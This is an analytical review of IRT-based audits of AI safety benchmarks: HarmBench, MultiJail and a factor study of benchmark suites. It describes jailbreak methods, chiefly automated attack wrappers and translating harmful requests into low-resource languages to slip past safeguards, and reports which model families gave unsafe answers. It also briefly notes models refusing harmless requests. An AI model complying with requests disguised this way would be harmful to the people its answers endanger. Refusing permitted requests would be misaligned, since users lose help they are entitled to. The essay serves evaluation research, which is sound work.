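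HarmBench labels each text request by harm domain and type of task. The seven domains are cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons or drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment, other illegal activities, and general harm. *Standard* items are short requests that stand alone. *Contextual* items add a passage of background that the request refers to, so a harmful answer is more specific and harder to find elsewhere. One of the researchers tried to answer 20 contextual requests with a search engine and succeeded on none, but succeeded on half of a sample from AdvBench. *Copyright* items are requests for the model to output copyrighted text.

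On standard and contextual items, a model fails if it clearly tries to comply, even if, for example, the code it writes doesn't work. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to keep a model's capability out of its safety score. On copyright items, a model fails only if its output contains the protected text, so a model that tries to comply but gets the words wrong passes. A program checks the output against stored hashes (digital fingerprints) of the text.

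HarmBench's results already suggested that its score might reflect more than one trait. On average across language models, attacks succeeded about equally often in every domain, but individual models differed substantially in the domains where they were weak.

### From HELM's grades to a response matrix

Stewart and colleagues took their data from HELM Safety, a leaderboard from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) that averages results from five datasets into one overall score. Two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, grade each HarmBench answer, and HELM averages their grades (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024, *HELM Safety*).

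HELM sends the requests directly. According to *HarmBench*, an entry in Stanford AIMS Lab's database of benchmarks, the original evaluation wraps them in 16 attack methods. Attacks can change how models rank. When Kaiyom and colleagues compared nine models on plain requests and under one automated attack, GPT-4 Turbo fell from 0.90 to 0.60 and Llama 3 8B from 0.73 to 0.63, which reversed their order. The audit measures refusals of plain requests, so its results may not hold for requests under attack.

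The audit used version 1.17.0 of the leaderboard, which listed 87 models. Six had incomplete data, leaving 81. The judges grade on a five-point scale, and Stewart and colleagues counted an answer as a pass only if both judges gave it the top mark. An answer that one judge marked down slightly is therefore treated the same as full compliance, and any errors by the judges carry over into the matrix. Two items dropped out at this stage. The remaining 398 are made up of 199 standard, 99 contextual and 100 copyright items.

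HarmBench was one of four benchmarks in HELM that could plausibly measure refusal of harmful requests. The others were SimpleSafetyTests (100 short and plainly unsafe prompts), AnthropicRedTeam (conversations in which testers tried to provoke harmful answers) and XSTest, which has a harmful subset. But the 81 models passed an average of 67% of the items in HarmBench, compared with 92% to 94% in each of the other three.

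At a pass rate of 93%, only five or six of 81 models fail an average item. That is too few to show reliably whether the models that fail one item also tend to fail another, which a test of dimensionality depends on. About 27 models fail an average HarmBench item. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) gives the previous version's scores for six well-known models. Their HarmBench scores ranged from 0.40 for Grok-4 to 0.98 for GPT-5, while every score on the other four datasets was between 0.92 and 1.00.

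Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, are more optimistic about saturated benchmarks. On AnthropicRedTeam, 67 of their 77 models scored above 0.95, but a 2PL with one trait still spread those models from θ = 1.19 to θ = 6.06. This ranking has some basis, since a model that scores 0.957 fails 43 of the 1,000 items and one that scores 0.999 fails only one. But testing dimensionality requires knowing which failures occur together, not just the item-weighted number of failures used for ranking. A model with one failure provides almost no information about that, so dropping the three datasets was reasonable.

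HarmBench may be saturating too. Stanford AIMS Lab already labels it saturated, and in the audit OpenAI's models passed 87% of the items on average and Anthropic's 89%. The newest models in the audit date from November 2025, and the leaderboard won't show how newer ones score because HELM has accepted no new evaluations since June 2026 under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*.

### One trait, three or seven

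HarmBench failed the eigenvalue check that Stewart and colleagues used as a first screen, since several eigenvalues exceeded the random cut-off.

They then compared how well different IRT models predicted hidden responses across five random splits. For each split, they fitted each model from 20 random starting points and kept the fit that best matched the training responses. The confirmatory models assign items to traits by type or harm domain.

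| IRT model | Traits | Log-loss, training responses | Log-loss, hidden responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch | 1 | 0.314 | 0.330 |
| 2PL | 1 | 0.466 | 0.470 |
| Three-parameter | 1 | 0.292 | 0.322 |
| Exploratory 2PL | 2 | 0.244 | 0.287 |
| Exploratory 2PL | 3 | 0.243 | 0.284 |
| Exploratory 2PL | 10 | 0.247 | 0.284 |
| Rasch, by item type | 3 | 0.244 | 0.263 |
| 2PL, by item type | 3 | 0.225 | 0.258 |
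| Three-parameter, by item type | 3 | 0.230 | 0.261 |
| 2PL, by harm domain | 7 | 0.218 | 0.255 |

The last column is from the paper, and the training column follows from its AIC values, as explained below.

The best model with one trait had a log-loss of 0.322 on the hidden responses. Separate traits for standard, contextual and copyright items lowered it to 0.258, and seven traits, one per harm domain, to 0.255. In more familiar terms, the typical probability that the model gave to what actually happened rose from about 72% to 77%. (This is the geometric mean, e raised to minus the log-loss.)

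The improvement from one trait to three was between 0.060 and 0.067 in all five splits. Within each split, the worst of the 20 three-trait fits beat the best of the 20 one-trait fits. But every split holds out different responses from the same 81 models, so another pool of models might not give the same result.

A single trait does explain a lot of the results. Stanford AIMS Lab fitted a Rasch model to responses from the same leaderboard and got an AUC of 0.924 on hidden responses. This means that for a randomly chosen hidden pass and hidden failure, the Rasch model gives the pass a higher probability of passing about 92% of the time. HarmBench seems to measure a strong common tendency plus some narrower ones, so its score can rank AI models sensibly overall and still mix several properties.

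Spagliardi and colleagues also fitted a one-trait 2PL to HarmBench, using 77 models and all 400 items. On each of their six benchmarks, ranking the models by θ gave almost the same order as ranking them by pass rate, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97. Because θ and the pass rate summarize the same responses, they would agree just as well if both measured a blend of traits, so the correlation is not evidence for a single trait. The researchers warn that safety may not be one trait.

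The gap between 0.258 and 0.255 is smaller than the variation between splits, and Stewart and colleagues prefer three traits to seven because three need fewer parameters. They don't claim to have found the true number. Both versions give copyright items their own trait, so their similar performance could mean that separating copyright from the other items matters most.

The correlations between traits point in the same direction:

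| Traits | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Standard and contextual | 0.785 |
| Contextual and copyright | 0.603 |
| Standard and copyright | 0.451 |
| Pairs of harm domains without copyright | mostly 0.65 to 0.85 |
| Copyright and each other harm domain | 0.34 to 0.64 |

If the 81 models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.68 to 0.86 for the first correlation and 0.26 to 0.61 for the third. The real uncertainty is greater because many of the models are closely related and their traits are estimates. Still, models that refuse standard requests also tend to refuse contextual ones, while the link to how they handle copyrighted text is much weaker.

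To test whether copyright explained the whole improvement, the researchers removed those 100 items and compared one-trait and two-trait models on the standard and contextual requests. The two-trait model predicted better in all five new splits, but it lowered log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278. If the non-copyright items in the full benchmark had improved by the same 0.015, they would have contributed about 0.011 of the overall 0.064 improvement, or roughly a sixth. This estimate is rough because the splits and IRT models differ, but it suggests that copyright accounts for most of the gain.

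The follow-up divided the remaining requests by type, not by harm domain, so it leaves open whether cybercrime and harassment would still need separate traits once copyright requests are excluded. Their correlations are well below 1, but there is little predictive evidence for separating them.

### A statistical model that fits worse than a special case of itself

One row of the results looks wrong. The 2PL with one trait has a log-loss of 0.470, far worse than the Rasch model's 0.330, even though the Rasch model is a 2PL in which every discrimination equals 1.

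A more flexible model can predict hidden responses worse if it has fitted noise in the training responses. In that case it should fit the training responses at least as well as the simpler one. The paper's AIC values make it possible to check. AIC is 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of fitted parameters and L is the likelihood of the training responses. Subtracting 2k leaves a measure of misfit:

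- Rasch: 17,158 − 2 × 479 = 16,200
- 2PL: 25,806 − 2 × 877 = 24,052
- Three-parameter: 17,600 − 2 × 1,275 = 15,050

Halving these and dividing by the roughly 25,800 training responses gives the log-losses in the table. The 2PL fits the training responses much worse than the Rasch model does, and about as badly as it fits the hidden ones, so the problem is not overfitting. The software failed to find good parameter values, even though setting every discrimination to 1 would have matched the Rasch model.

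Lalor and Rodriguez (2022) explain that the software, py-irt, uses variational inference instead of maximising the likelihood exactly. This method looks for a simple distribution close to the true posterior distribution of the parameters. This approximation, together with prior assumptions about the parameters, could make the larger model fit slightly worse than the smaller one. It is hard to see how they could explain a shortfall this big in a fit that was working properly.

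Other researchers have had trouble with similar methods. In a simulation in *β⁴-IRT* (2023), a related IRT model gave 109 of 1,000 discriminations the wrong sign, so it predicted that better test-takers were more likely to fail those items. *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (2021) reports degenerate results from variational fits with very loose priors, and uses tighter ones instead. Either problem could have occurred here, but the published fit statistics aren't enough to distinguish them. A poor starting point is a less likely explanation, since this fit was the best of 20 from different starting points.

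Having few language models is a problem for any 2PL, but the problem doesn't usually look like this. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes a 2PL that was fitted to only 15 language models, never converged, and produced θ values from −15.9 to 11.1. Its likelihood was still better than the Rasch model's, as expected with twice as many parameters.

HarmBench itself doesn't seem to be the cause either. Using a larger pool of models and a different estimation method, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that the 2PL fitted better than the Rasch model on eight benchmarks, including HarmBench. In their split-half check, though, the top HarmBench items kept only 38% of their discrimination without priors, and 76% with them.

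The anomaly undermines one of the audit's comparisons. The paper describes a sharp improvement in log-loss from the one-trait 2PL, at 0.470, to the exploratory models, at about 0.28. Most of that drop comes from the 2PL's faulty fit, since the exploratory models' log-loss is only about 0.045 lower than the Rasch model's.

The exploratory fits have a similar problem. The confirmatory model is a special case of the exploratory model with three traits, yet the exploratory model fits the training responses worse (0.243 against 0.225). The exploratory model with ten traits also fits them slightly worse than the one with two. Priors may explain some of this, but these worse fits make the flat results from two traits to ten poor evidence about how many traits there are.

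The case against a single trait still holds because it doesn't depend on the faulty fit. With Rasch models, moving from one trait to three lowers the log-loss from 0.330 to 0.263. With three-parameter models, it falls from 0.322 to 0.261. BIC, which penalises extra parameters more heavily than AIC, is also better with three traits in both cases. The main comparison is between the best one-trait model of any kind, at 0.322, and a 2PL with three traits, at 0.258, and neither shows the same failure.

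The follow-up result without copyright items is less certain because its one-trait model is again a 2PL. With a log-loss of 0.293, this model clearly didn't fail as badly as the 2PL on the full benchmark, but there are no Rasch or three-parameter results for the same items to compare it with. On the full benchmark, the choice between a one-trait Rasch model and a one-trait three-parameter model changes the log-loss by 0.008, so the 0.015 gain from a second trait could partly reflect how the models were estimated. Fitting a one-trait Rasch model to the 298 remaining items would test this and take little computation.

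### OpenAI's models against Anthropic's

The audit's second test was for differential item functioning (DIF) between developers. Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI (21 models) with Anthropic (11 models) because no other developer had at least eight models in the pool.

They sorted the models into three bands by estimated θ and applied the Mantel-Haenszel method to each item. To set the cut-off, they simulated 5,000 response matrices without DIF, recorded the largest statistic in each, and flagged a real item only if its statistic exceeded 95% of those maxima. If the simulation is realistic, this *family-wise* cut-off limits the chance of any false flag among the tested items to about 5%. As a check, they ran a logistic regression on θ and developer.

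| Models matched on | Flags, Mantel-Haenszel | Flags, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| One HarmBench score | 13 | 17 |
| Separate scores for three item types | 1 | 2 |
| Separate scores for seven harm domains | 2 | 5 |

After matching within item types, one Mantel-Haenszel flag remained, on a contextual item. After matching within harm domains, two remained, both on cybercrime items. The logistic regression flagged four cybercrime items and one misinformation item.

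Stewart and colleagues warn against concluding that the DIF was an artefact of mixing different kinds of item, because the narrower scores come from the same items they are used to test. Suppose Anthropic's models were stricter than OpenAI's about cybercrime and equally strict about everything else. If an analyst matched models on their overall score, Anthropic's would pass cybercrime items more often than their OpenAI counterparts, and those items would show DIF. If the analyst instead matched them on their cybercrime score, each model would be compared with one equally strict about cybercrime, and the DIF would disappear. The developers would still differ as much as before, but the analyst would now count this as a difference in θ.

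A general difference in strictness about cybercrime can't explain the cybercrime items that remain flagged, because the cybercrime score already accounts for it. Unless those flags are due to chance, they reflect something more specific, such as the wording of the requests, a developer's policy on one topic or how the judges read the answers.

The fall from 13 flags to one also exaggerates the change. With a looser cut-off that tests each item separately, Mantel-Haenszel flagged 94 of the 398 items under the single score and 50 after matching within item types. Chance would produce about 20. Of the 50, 27 were standard items, compared with about 10 expected by chance, and 16 were contextual, compared with about five. The other seven were copyright items, about as many as chance would produce. Some differences between the two developers' models probably remain within the standard and contextual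 items, but most are too small to meet the stricter cut-off.

The strict test is weak because the groups are so small. The 32 models are split across three bands, each with an average of seven models from OpenAI and fewer than four from Anthropic, so the test will detect only very large differences. It may also flag differences that aren't real, because the simulation treats the models as independent even though four of Anthropic's 11 entries are two models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, each with and without extended thinking.

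The estimation problem could also affect the single-score test, because its bands and simulated matrices both depend on a fitted IRT model. If the test used the faulty one-trait 2PL, it may have matched the models badly and compared them with an unrealistic baseline, which could have produced some of the 13 flags. Sorting the models by pass rate, which gives the same order as a Rasch θ when every model answers every item, would show how many flags remain.

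The researchers also compared 48 closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with 33 models whose weights are largely open. The closed models passed 77.6% of the HarmBench items and the open ones 50.7%, but no item met the family-wise cut-off for DIF, whether the analysis used one score, three or seven. This pattern fits impact without DIF. The gap of 27 percentage points seems to be spread over the items much as a difference in θ would predict, so there is little reason to attribute it to a few unfair items.

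HarmBench may still have DIF despite this result. The closed group includes both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so differences between them can partly cancel out when that group is compared with the open one. The looser cut-off also flagged 41 items under the single score, about twice the number expected by chance. After matching within item types, 16 of the 100 copyright items still had flags, compared with five expected.

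### Why copyright is different

Stewart and colleagues suggest that copyright items separate from the rest because they depend mostly on memory. Even a model that doesn't refuse can reproduce a protected text only if it memorised the text during training. *CopyBench* (2024), a benchmark for this kind of copying, likewise treats memorisation as the root cause. Declining a request for help with a weapon or a fraud depends much more on whether the model recognises the harm and has learned to refuse.

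The original HarmBench results support this. Within model families, Mazeika and colleagues found no relationship between size and resistance to attack, except on copyright items, where attacks succeeded more often against the largest models. They explained this by the smaller models' inability to reproduce the texts. Under the original scoring rule, a small model that refused nothing and had memorised nothing would pass every copyright item, and these items make up a quarter of the text benchmark. A larger model that also refused nothing would get a lower safety score because it had memorised more.

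This clearly violates the causal condition in Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden's definition of validity, at least if the test is supposed to measure refusal. The items may still be useful for another purpose. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) distinguishes benchmarks that measure how much protected text a model reproduces from those that measure how it responds to copyright-sensitive prompts, such as how often it refuses. A developer worried about lawsuits might want both kinds, but a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

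The explanation is less certain for the audit's own data. Instead of the hash-based check, HELM uses two judges that grade how harmful an answer is, and they could fail a model for confidently inventing a passage that appears in no book. To the extent they do, HELM's copyright items measure willingness to comply more than memory. The audit didn't measure memorisation directly or repeat the analysis with the original scoring, and it says only that memory is "probably" the reason for the separation.

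HarmBench's design makes this hard to resolve because copyright is both a harm domain and a type of task, and the same 100 items make up both. If models behave differently on these items, the cause could be the subject (developers may have different policies on copyright) or the need to recall a text word for word. One way to tell would be to ask the same models for equally famous passages that are out of copyright, which they have no reason to refuse. If the models that recall those passages best also fail the copyright items, memory is the likely cause.

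## MultiJail: the same requests in ten languages

HarmBench's domains contain different requests, so a gap between two domains may come from the particular requests in each. MultiJail partly avoids this problem by keeping the requests the same and changing the language. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built it for *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* from 15 harmful English requests in OpenAI's GPT-4 report and 300 from conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful answers from Anthropic's models. Native speakers translated all 315 into nine languages. Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese each make up more than 1% of a large archive of web pages; Arabic, Korean and Thai each make up between 0.1% and 1%; and Bengali, Swahili and Javanese each make up less than 0.1%.

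In 2023, English was the safest language. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 0.95% of the English requests, an average of 5.96% of the translated ones, and 10.16% of those in the three low-resource languages (the ones with the least text online). The model's safeguards may have been weaker outside English, or the translations may have changed the requests. A translation can be vaguer or milder than the original, or wrong, in which case it is no longer the same test item. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate these possibilities by fitting an IRT model to a new, much larger set of answers.

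### Ten answers to every request

They tested 16 models from five families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and DeepSeek. Most models ran at four levels of output randomness, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered each request ten times in each language, for about 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as safe. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 2.3% to 28.1% across configurations.

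The researchers chose to collect ten answers per request instead of one based on a simulation. They generated responses from a single trait, then measured how much of the variation fell along the first principal component, the axis that captures the most variation. It captured 24% with one answer per request, 73% with ten, and more than 85% with 30.

A simple formula nearly reproduces these figures. If chance contributes n times as much variance to a single answer as the trait does, averaging k answers divides the chance variance by k. The trait's share of the variance is then 1/(1 + n/k). This share is 24% for a single answer, so n is about 3.2, and the formula predicts 76% for ten answers and 90% for 30.

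An analyst with one answer per request could therefore look at data with a single trait and see mostly unexplained variation. The simulation can't show that real refusals have a single trait, because the researchers built one into it. (In the real answers, the first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, so they fitted one trait for all kinds of harm.)

Ordinary scoring is also less reliable when it uses only one response per prompt. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found that this misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, and recommends using at least three responses. On MultiJail, models' answers varied more between safe and unsafe in low-resource languages and least in English, so a single run would compare a fairly stable English score with noisier scores in other languages.

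Repetition makes each cell of the response matrix more precise, but it doesn't add test-takers. For most purposes, the study has 16 test-takers rather than 61, because two configurations of the same model differed by only 0.044 in θ on average, compared with 0.465 for configurations of different models with similar unsafe rates.

### Separating the model, the language and the request

The IRT model is a 2PL with extra terms for language. The probability that model j answers request i safely in language L is

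P(safe) = σ(αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)])

The first bracket describes the model and the second describes the request:

- θⱼ is the model's robustness, its general tendency to answer safely.
- δⱼL is the model's own shift in language L. A negative value means that it is less safe there than in English.
- βᵢ is the request's difficulty in English.
- γL is the language's overall difficulty, which applies to every request.
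- τᵢL is what remains: how much harder this request is in this language than βᵢ and γL predict. This is the DIF.

The discrimination αᵢ is the same in every language. English is the reference, so δ, γ and τ are all zero there.

For a request with α = 1 and β = 0, a model with θ = 2 answers safely in English with probability σ(2) ≈ 0.88. If Bengali has δ = −0.3 and γ = 0.5, the probability falls to σ(1.2) ≈ 0.77 for a request with no DIF. If the translation also has τ = 1.5, it falls to σ(−0.3) ≈ 0.43.

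Because δ is zero in English, θ is by definition the model's robustness in English. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless call it language-agnostic. When they repeated the fit with each of the other nine languages as the reference, the rankings of the 61 configurations by θ had an average correlation of 0.88 with one another. That is high, but a language-agnostic measure wouldn't depend on the choice of reference language.

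As with harm domains, the responses can't show whether the Swahili requests are harder (a higher γ) or all the models are less careful in Swahili (a lower δ). The priors determine how the gap is divided between γ and δ, but the difference between two models' δ in the same language doesn't depend on that division.

### Forty anchors and a sparsity prior

In the responses, a language's γ also looks the same as a shift shared by all its τ values. To fix the scale, the researchers chose 40 anchor requests whose τ should be close to zero in every language, so that only the language's γ shifts them.

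First they dropped requests that models answered safely less than 5% or more than 95% of the time. For each remaining request, they compared English with each of the nine other languages using Lord's χ², which measures how much the request's difficulty and discrimination differ between the two languages, relative to the uncertainty in the estimates. They averaged the nine values and kept the 40 requests with the lowest averages as anchors. Because this selection method is a rule of thumb, they gave the anchors' τ a narrow prior around zero instead of fixing it at zero.

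The usual procedure, which repeatedly discards items with DIF, had discarded every item. Hardly any request seems to keep its relative difficulty in all ten languages. The 40 anchors are the best of an imperfect set, and how much better they are than the other candidates depends on the measure. In a separate check with logistic regression, the median χ² for DIF was 20.0 for the anchors and 51.8 for the other candidates. The corresponding effect sizes were nearly equal, at 0.056 and 0.063.

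The other 275 requests get a *horseshoe* prior on τ, which pulls most values towards zero but lets a few stay large if the responses strongly support them. This assumes that most requests have little DIF and a minority have a lot. The assumption also helps fix the scale. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, explain why using a similar but simpler rule, which is to choose the solution with the smallest sum of absolute DIF effects among all the equivalent ones. In a Rasch model, this sets the median effect to zero. If the true effects on five items are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8, the median is already zero and the rule recovers the true effects. If most of the items had shifted in the same direction, the rule would put the zero point in the wrong place, and it would be impossible to detect the error from the responses.

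Zhang and colleagues tested their anchor selection for this weakness by simulating responses with known DIF. When half the requests had DIF, equally often in each direction, 4% of the chosen anchors were faulty. When all the DIF made requests harder, 60% were faulty, which is worse than picking anchors at random. When the simulation used the mix of directions and sizes estimated from the real data, 27% were faulty. They acknowledge that this last simulation is partly circular, since those estimates depend on the anchors.

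The real data don't look very sparse. The median size of τ was 0.46 and the average discrimination was 2.72, which multiply to a shift of 1.25 in log-odds. That is about twice the 0.64 at which the Educational Testing Service can class DIF as moderate to large, and it would lower a 90% chance of a safe answer to 72%. If DIF is this common, the division between a language's γ and its τ values depends heavily on the prior.

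Widespread DIF also occurs outside safety tests. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested more than 100 smaller language models on translated maths and general-knowledge questions. Relative to English, 48.3% of the maths items and 31.8% of the knowledge items had significant DIF. They also chose their anchors from the data, picking the items whose difficulty rank varied least between languages, so the exact percentages have the same weakness. But arithmetic problems have one correct answer in any language, so it would be surprising if translation affected harmful requests less.

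The same study raises doubts about using one αᵢ for all ten languages. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1, the languages' rankings of the maths items agreed at 0.53 for difficulty but only 0.19 for discrimination. Discrimination also seems to vary by language in MultiJail, where the logistic regression found non-uniform DIF in an average of 5.6 of the nine languages for ordinary requests and three of nine even for the anchors. A model with a fixed αᵢ cannot represent such differences, so some of them probably distort its estimates of τ.

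### Models that are least safe in English

English had the most unsafe answers in 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. Across the 16 Grok configurations combined, 22.0% of answers were unsafe in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. In the eight Grok configurations that don't reason before answering, 35.4% of answers were unsafe in English and 18.8% in Bengali. GPT models often showed the older pattern, with their highest unsafe rates in Swahili or Javanese.

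The count of 22 overstates how common the reversal is. When the researchers kept only one configuration of each model, the reversal appeared in six of 16 models, four of them versions of Grok. In other recent tests, models were still safer in English. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report on a joint exercise by government AI institutes in which two open-weight models had slightly weaker safeguards in nine other languages than in English. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) finds that models refuse fewer harmful requests in languages with fewer resources. The reversal seems to be specific to particular model families.

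Some of Grok's safe answers in Bengali or Javanese may come from failing to understand the question, so Zhang and colleagues had another model look for signs of this, such as answers that asked for a translation or were unrelated to the request. It found them in about 2.2% of Grok's answers in the three low-resource languages. Excluding these answers changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point, and the rate in English remained much higher. The check would miss refusals from a model that understood only enough of a request to find it suspicious, but the researchers also read 300 of the reversed configurations' answers alongside the requests. Typically, the English answer complied in detail, while the answer to the same request in a low-resource language was a short refusal.

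Translation is a more serious alternative explanation. If translation weakened the requests, models would look less safe in English even if they were equally careful in every language. The researchers' best reply is that all the models saw the same translations. A fault in the Bengali text could make every model look safer in Bengali, but it can't easily explain why Grok does better in Bengali than in English while other families do worse. The claim that Grok's pattern differs from GPT's is therefore better supported than the claim that Grok is more careful in Bengali than in English.

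They repeated the analysis on XSafety, a benchmark with 14 categories in ten languages, four of which are also in MultiJail. They left out eight Gemini configurations after technical errors. Of the remaining 53, 22 were least safe in English, the same number as on MultiJail, but half of the Grok configurations had dropped out of that group and eight GPT configurations had replaced them. Each request got only one answer, so some of this change could be noise. The replication is stronger evidence that reversals exist than that any particular model has one.

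XSafety is better evidence on translation than Zhang and colleagues realise, because most of its English requests are themselves translations. Zhang and colleagues describe both benchmarks as English-authored prompts translated into other languages, but Wang, Tu and colleagues, who built XSafety, took 13 of its 14 categories from a Chinese benchmark (*All Languages Matter*, 2023). They removed requests tied to Chinese culture, ran the rest through Google Translate, and paid professional translators to correct the results twice and adapt them to each language. If requests simply worked best in the language they were written in, Chinese would have the advantage in those 13 categories, not English.

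### Where τ is large

Adding τ improves prediction. With a random fifth of the observations hidden, the IRT model had an AUC of 0.888 without τ and 0.940 with it. A lookup table using only each request's average in each language reached 0.896. When the researchers hid all the models from one developer, τ still raised the AUC from 0.807 to 0.834, so much of what τ captures recurs across developers. The lookup table did better here, at 0.863, because it doesn't need to estimate θ for an unfamiliar family of models. When they hid a whole language, the AUC was 0.875 with or without τ, because τ can't be estimated for a language without any answers in it.

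The estimates of τ are also repeatable. Two halves of the data gave values that correlated at 0.90, and 90 of the 100 largest stayed in the top 100 when the random seed changed. Changing the reference language had a much greater effect. Two top-100 lists had an average Jaccard index of 0.38, meaning they shared about 55 entries, compared with three or four expected by chance. Some of the turnover is automatic, because a language has no τ values when it is the reference. Even so, a list of "requests that fail in translation" is partly a list of requests that differ from English. The reversal depends much less on the reference language. English remained the least safe language for 19 to 22 configurations under every reference.

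Among the 100 largest τ values, theft had the highest average, at 4.02. Property crime averaged 2.74 and weapons 2.70, compared with 2.17 for discrimination. The paper concludes that requests about physical harms change most between languages, and links this to earlier evidence that language models represent physical concepts less consistently across languages than abstract ones.

The figure for theft depends almost entirely on one request, about stealing a car. That request accounts for at least eight of the 18 theft entries, with τ between 2.4 and 8.6. The other ten average about 2.1, slightly below the average for discrimination. Weapons, with 16 entries, is a more reliable example, but fraud averages 2.78 even though it is not a physical harm. On XSafety, the two categories with the highest average τ were kinds of manipulative instruction, which don't fit the pattern either. Language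 and harm category together explain only 8.2% of the variation in τ on MultiJail, so most of the variation is specific to individual requests.

### Looking for the causes

Zhang and colleagues estimate that translation quality explains about 1% of the variation in τ. They scored every translation with four automatic measures, and had one native speaker per language rate the Chinese, Thai and Bengali versions, 945 in all. Better translations had slightly lower τ. The correlation averaged about −0.10 across the automatic measures, which gives the 1% estimate when squared, and was −0.01 for the native speakers' ratings.

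Bad translations were more common among the extreme cases, however. The native speakers rated 40 of the 945 translations as poor or unintelligible. Fifty translations picked at random would include about two of these, but the 50 with the highest τ included six. One Bengali version turned the request about stealing a car into a question about warming one up. In another case, a request about drugging someone's drink became a question about drinking it.

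These findings are compatible because only about 4% of the translations were poor, too few to explain much of the variation across all of them, even if each had a large effect. The 1% may also be too low. A mistranslation that removes the harm can raise or lower τ, depending on how models answer the new question and how the judge grades their answers, and these opposite effects cancel in a correlation with τ. Correlating quality with the absolute value of τ would avoid this.

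A high τ on a mistranslated request is also hard to interpret. For the Bengali question about warming a car, the judge marked 57% of the answers unsafe. Enough of the original request may have remained for models to guess its purpose and help with it. If they only explained how to warm up a car, the test and the grading were at fault, and no model was less safe in Bengali.

Mistranslation doesn't fully explain the large τ values for this request. The Thai version has a τ of 7.9 and isn't among the six faulty translations, and τ is also above 5 in Swahili, Javanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Italian. Because English is the reference, a single oddity in the English version would raise τ in every other language. For example, models may have learned to refuse a particular English idiom, or developers may have trained on that exact request. Wang and colleagues avoided OpenAI's and Anthropic's test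 data, which MultiJail uses, because of the high risk that developers had trained on it. Refitting the IRT model with Thai as the reference would help to test this explanation, since most of the large τ values for this request should disappear if the oddity is in the English version.

The native speakers also examined 30 translations they had rated perfect but that still had extreme τ. They found a cultural or conceptual gap in 12. Some requests mentioned things specific to the United States, such as the FBI or Social Security numbers. In five of the 12, the translation preserved the meaning but the request sounded less threatening, less specific, or more formal or casual than in English. Vij and colleagues reached a similar view from their own translations and recommend adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally.

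The count of 12 in 30 has no comparison group. Because MultiJail's requests are American in origin, the same speakers might have found as many gaps in well-translated requests with ordinary τ. They also knew they were looking for an explanation. Zhang and colleagues sensibly treat cultural mismatch as a plausible contributor to the outliers, not an established cause.

The judge seems to matter little overall, but more where τ is largest in either direction. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro regraded 9,450 answers, their disagreement with each other and with GPT-5.2 had a correlation of only 0.10 with the size of τ. But for the 100 request-and-language pairs with the largest τ in either direction, the judges disagreed 17.7% of the time, compared with 9.8% for the rest. τ had almost no correlation (0.01) with the number of tokens (the units of text that a model reads) in a translation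 relative to the English, and no significant correlation with the ambiguity of the original request.

The ambiguity check did reveal a problem with MultiJail itself. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English requests as harmless or mostly harmless on their surface. One asks how to *stop* criminals from using the asker's credit card. Answering such a request isn't unsafe, yet a model that refuses it is scored as safe for over-refusing. The native speakers also found noticeable problems in 66 translations besides the 40 poor ones, so about 11% were flawed. Deng and colleagues had aimed for a pass rate above 97% when a second group of native speakers checked a sample.

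All of this evidence about causes is correlational or depends on people explaining a result they have already seen. Test developers can check a cause more directly by revising the translation and giving the item again. *Retaining Translated Verbal Reasoning Items by Revising DIF Items* (Allalouf, 2018) describes a trial of this method on a test translated from Hebrew into Russian. A panel had attributed the DIF to differences in word difficulty, format, content and cultural relevance, and rewrote 37 items accordingly. DIF fell in 27 of them, significantly in 12, and rose in eight. The same experiment would be easy to run on MultiJail, because the models can answer the corrected requests without remembering the old ones. Any τ that remained after a good rewrite would be much harder to attribute to the wording.

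## Factor studies of whole suites of safety benchmarks

Developers usually report scores on several safety benchmarks. Researchers can test whether these benchmarks measure the same thing by correlating models' scores on whole benchmarks instead of their responses to single items.

The largest study of this kind, published by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues in August 2026, covered eight benchmarks and 192 models. They found that one trait could not explain the results and settled on three. Their case against a single trait is good, but the three traits match the benchmarks' three scoring methods suspiciously well.

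### From eight benchmarks to three factors

They collected one answer from each model to each prompt, with randomness set to zero, and scored the answers with the judge that each benchmark prescribes. They then fitted a separate 2PL to each of the eight benchmarks, which gave every model one value of θ per benchmark. The factor analysis used the 134 models that had a valid verdict on every item.

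*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the factor equation in its form for several measures at once:

x = Lf + e

Here x is a model's eight values of θ, f is its position on a smaller number of factors, L is the matrix of loadings, and e is the part of x that the factors don't explain. The analysis estimates the loadings that best reproduce the 28 correlations between pairs of benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues allowed the factors to correlate with each other.

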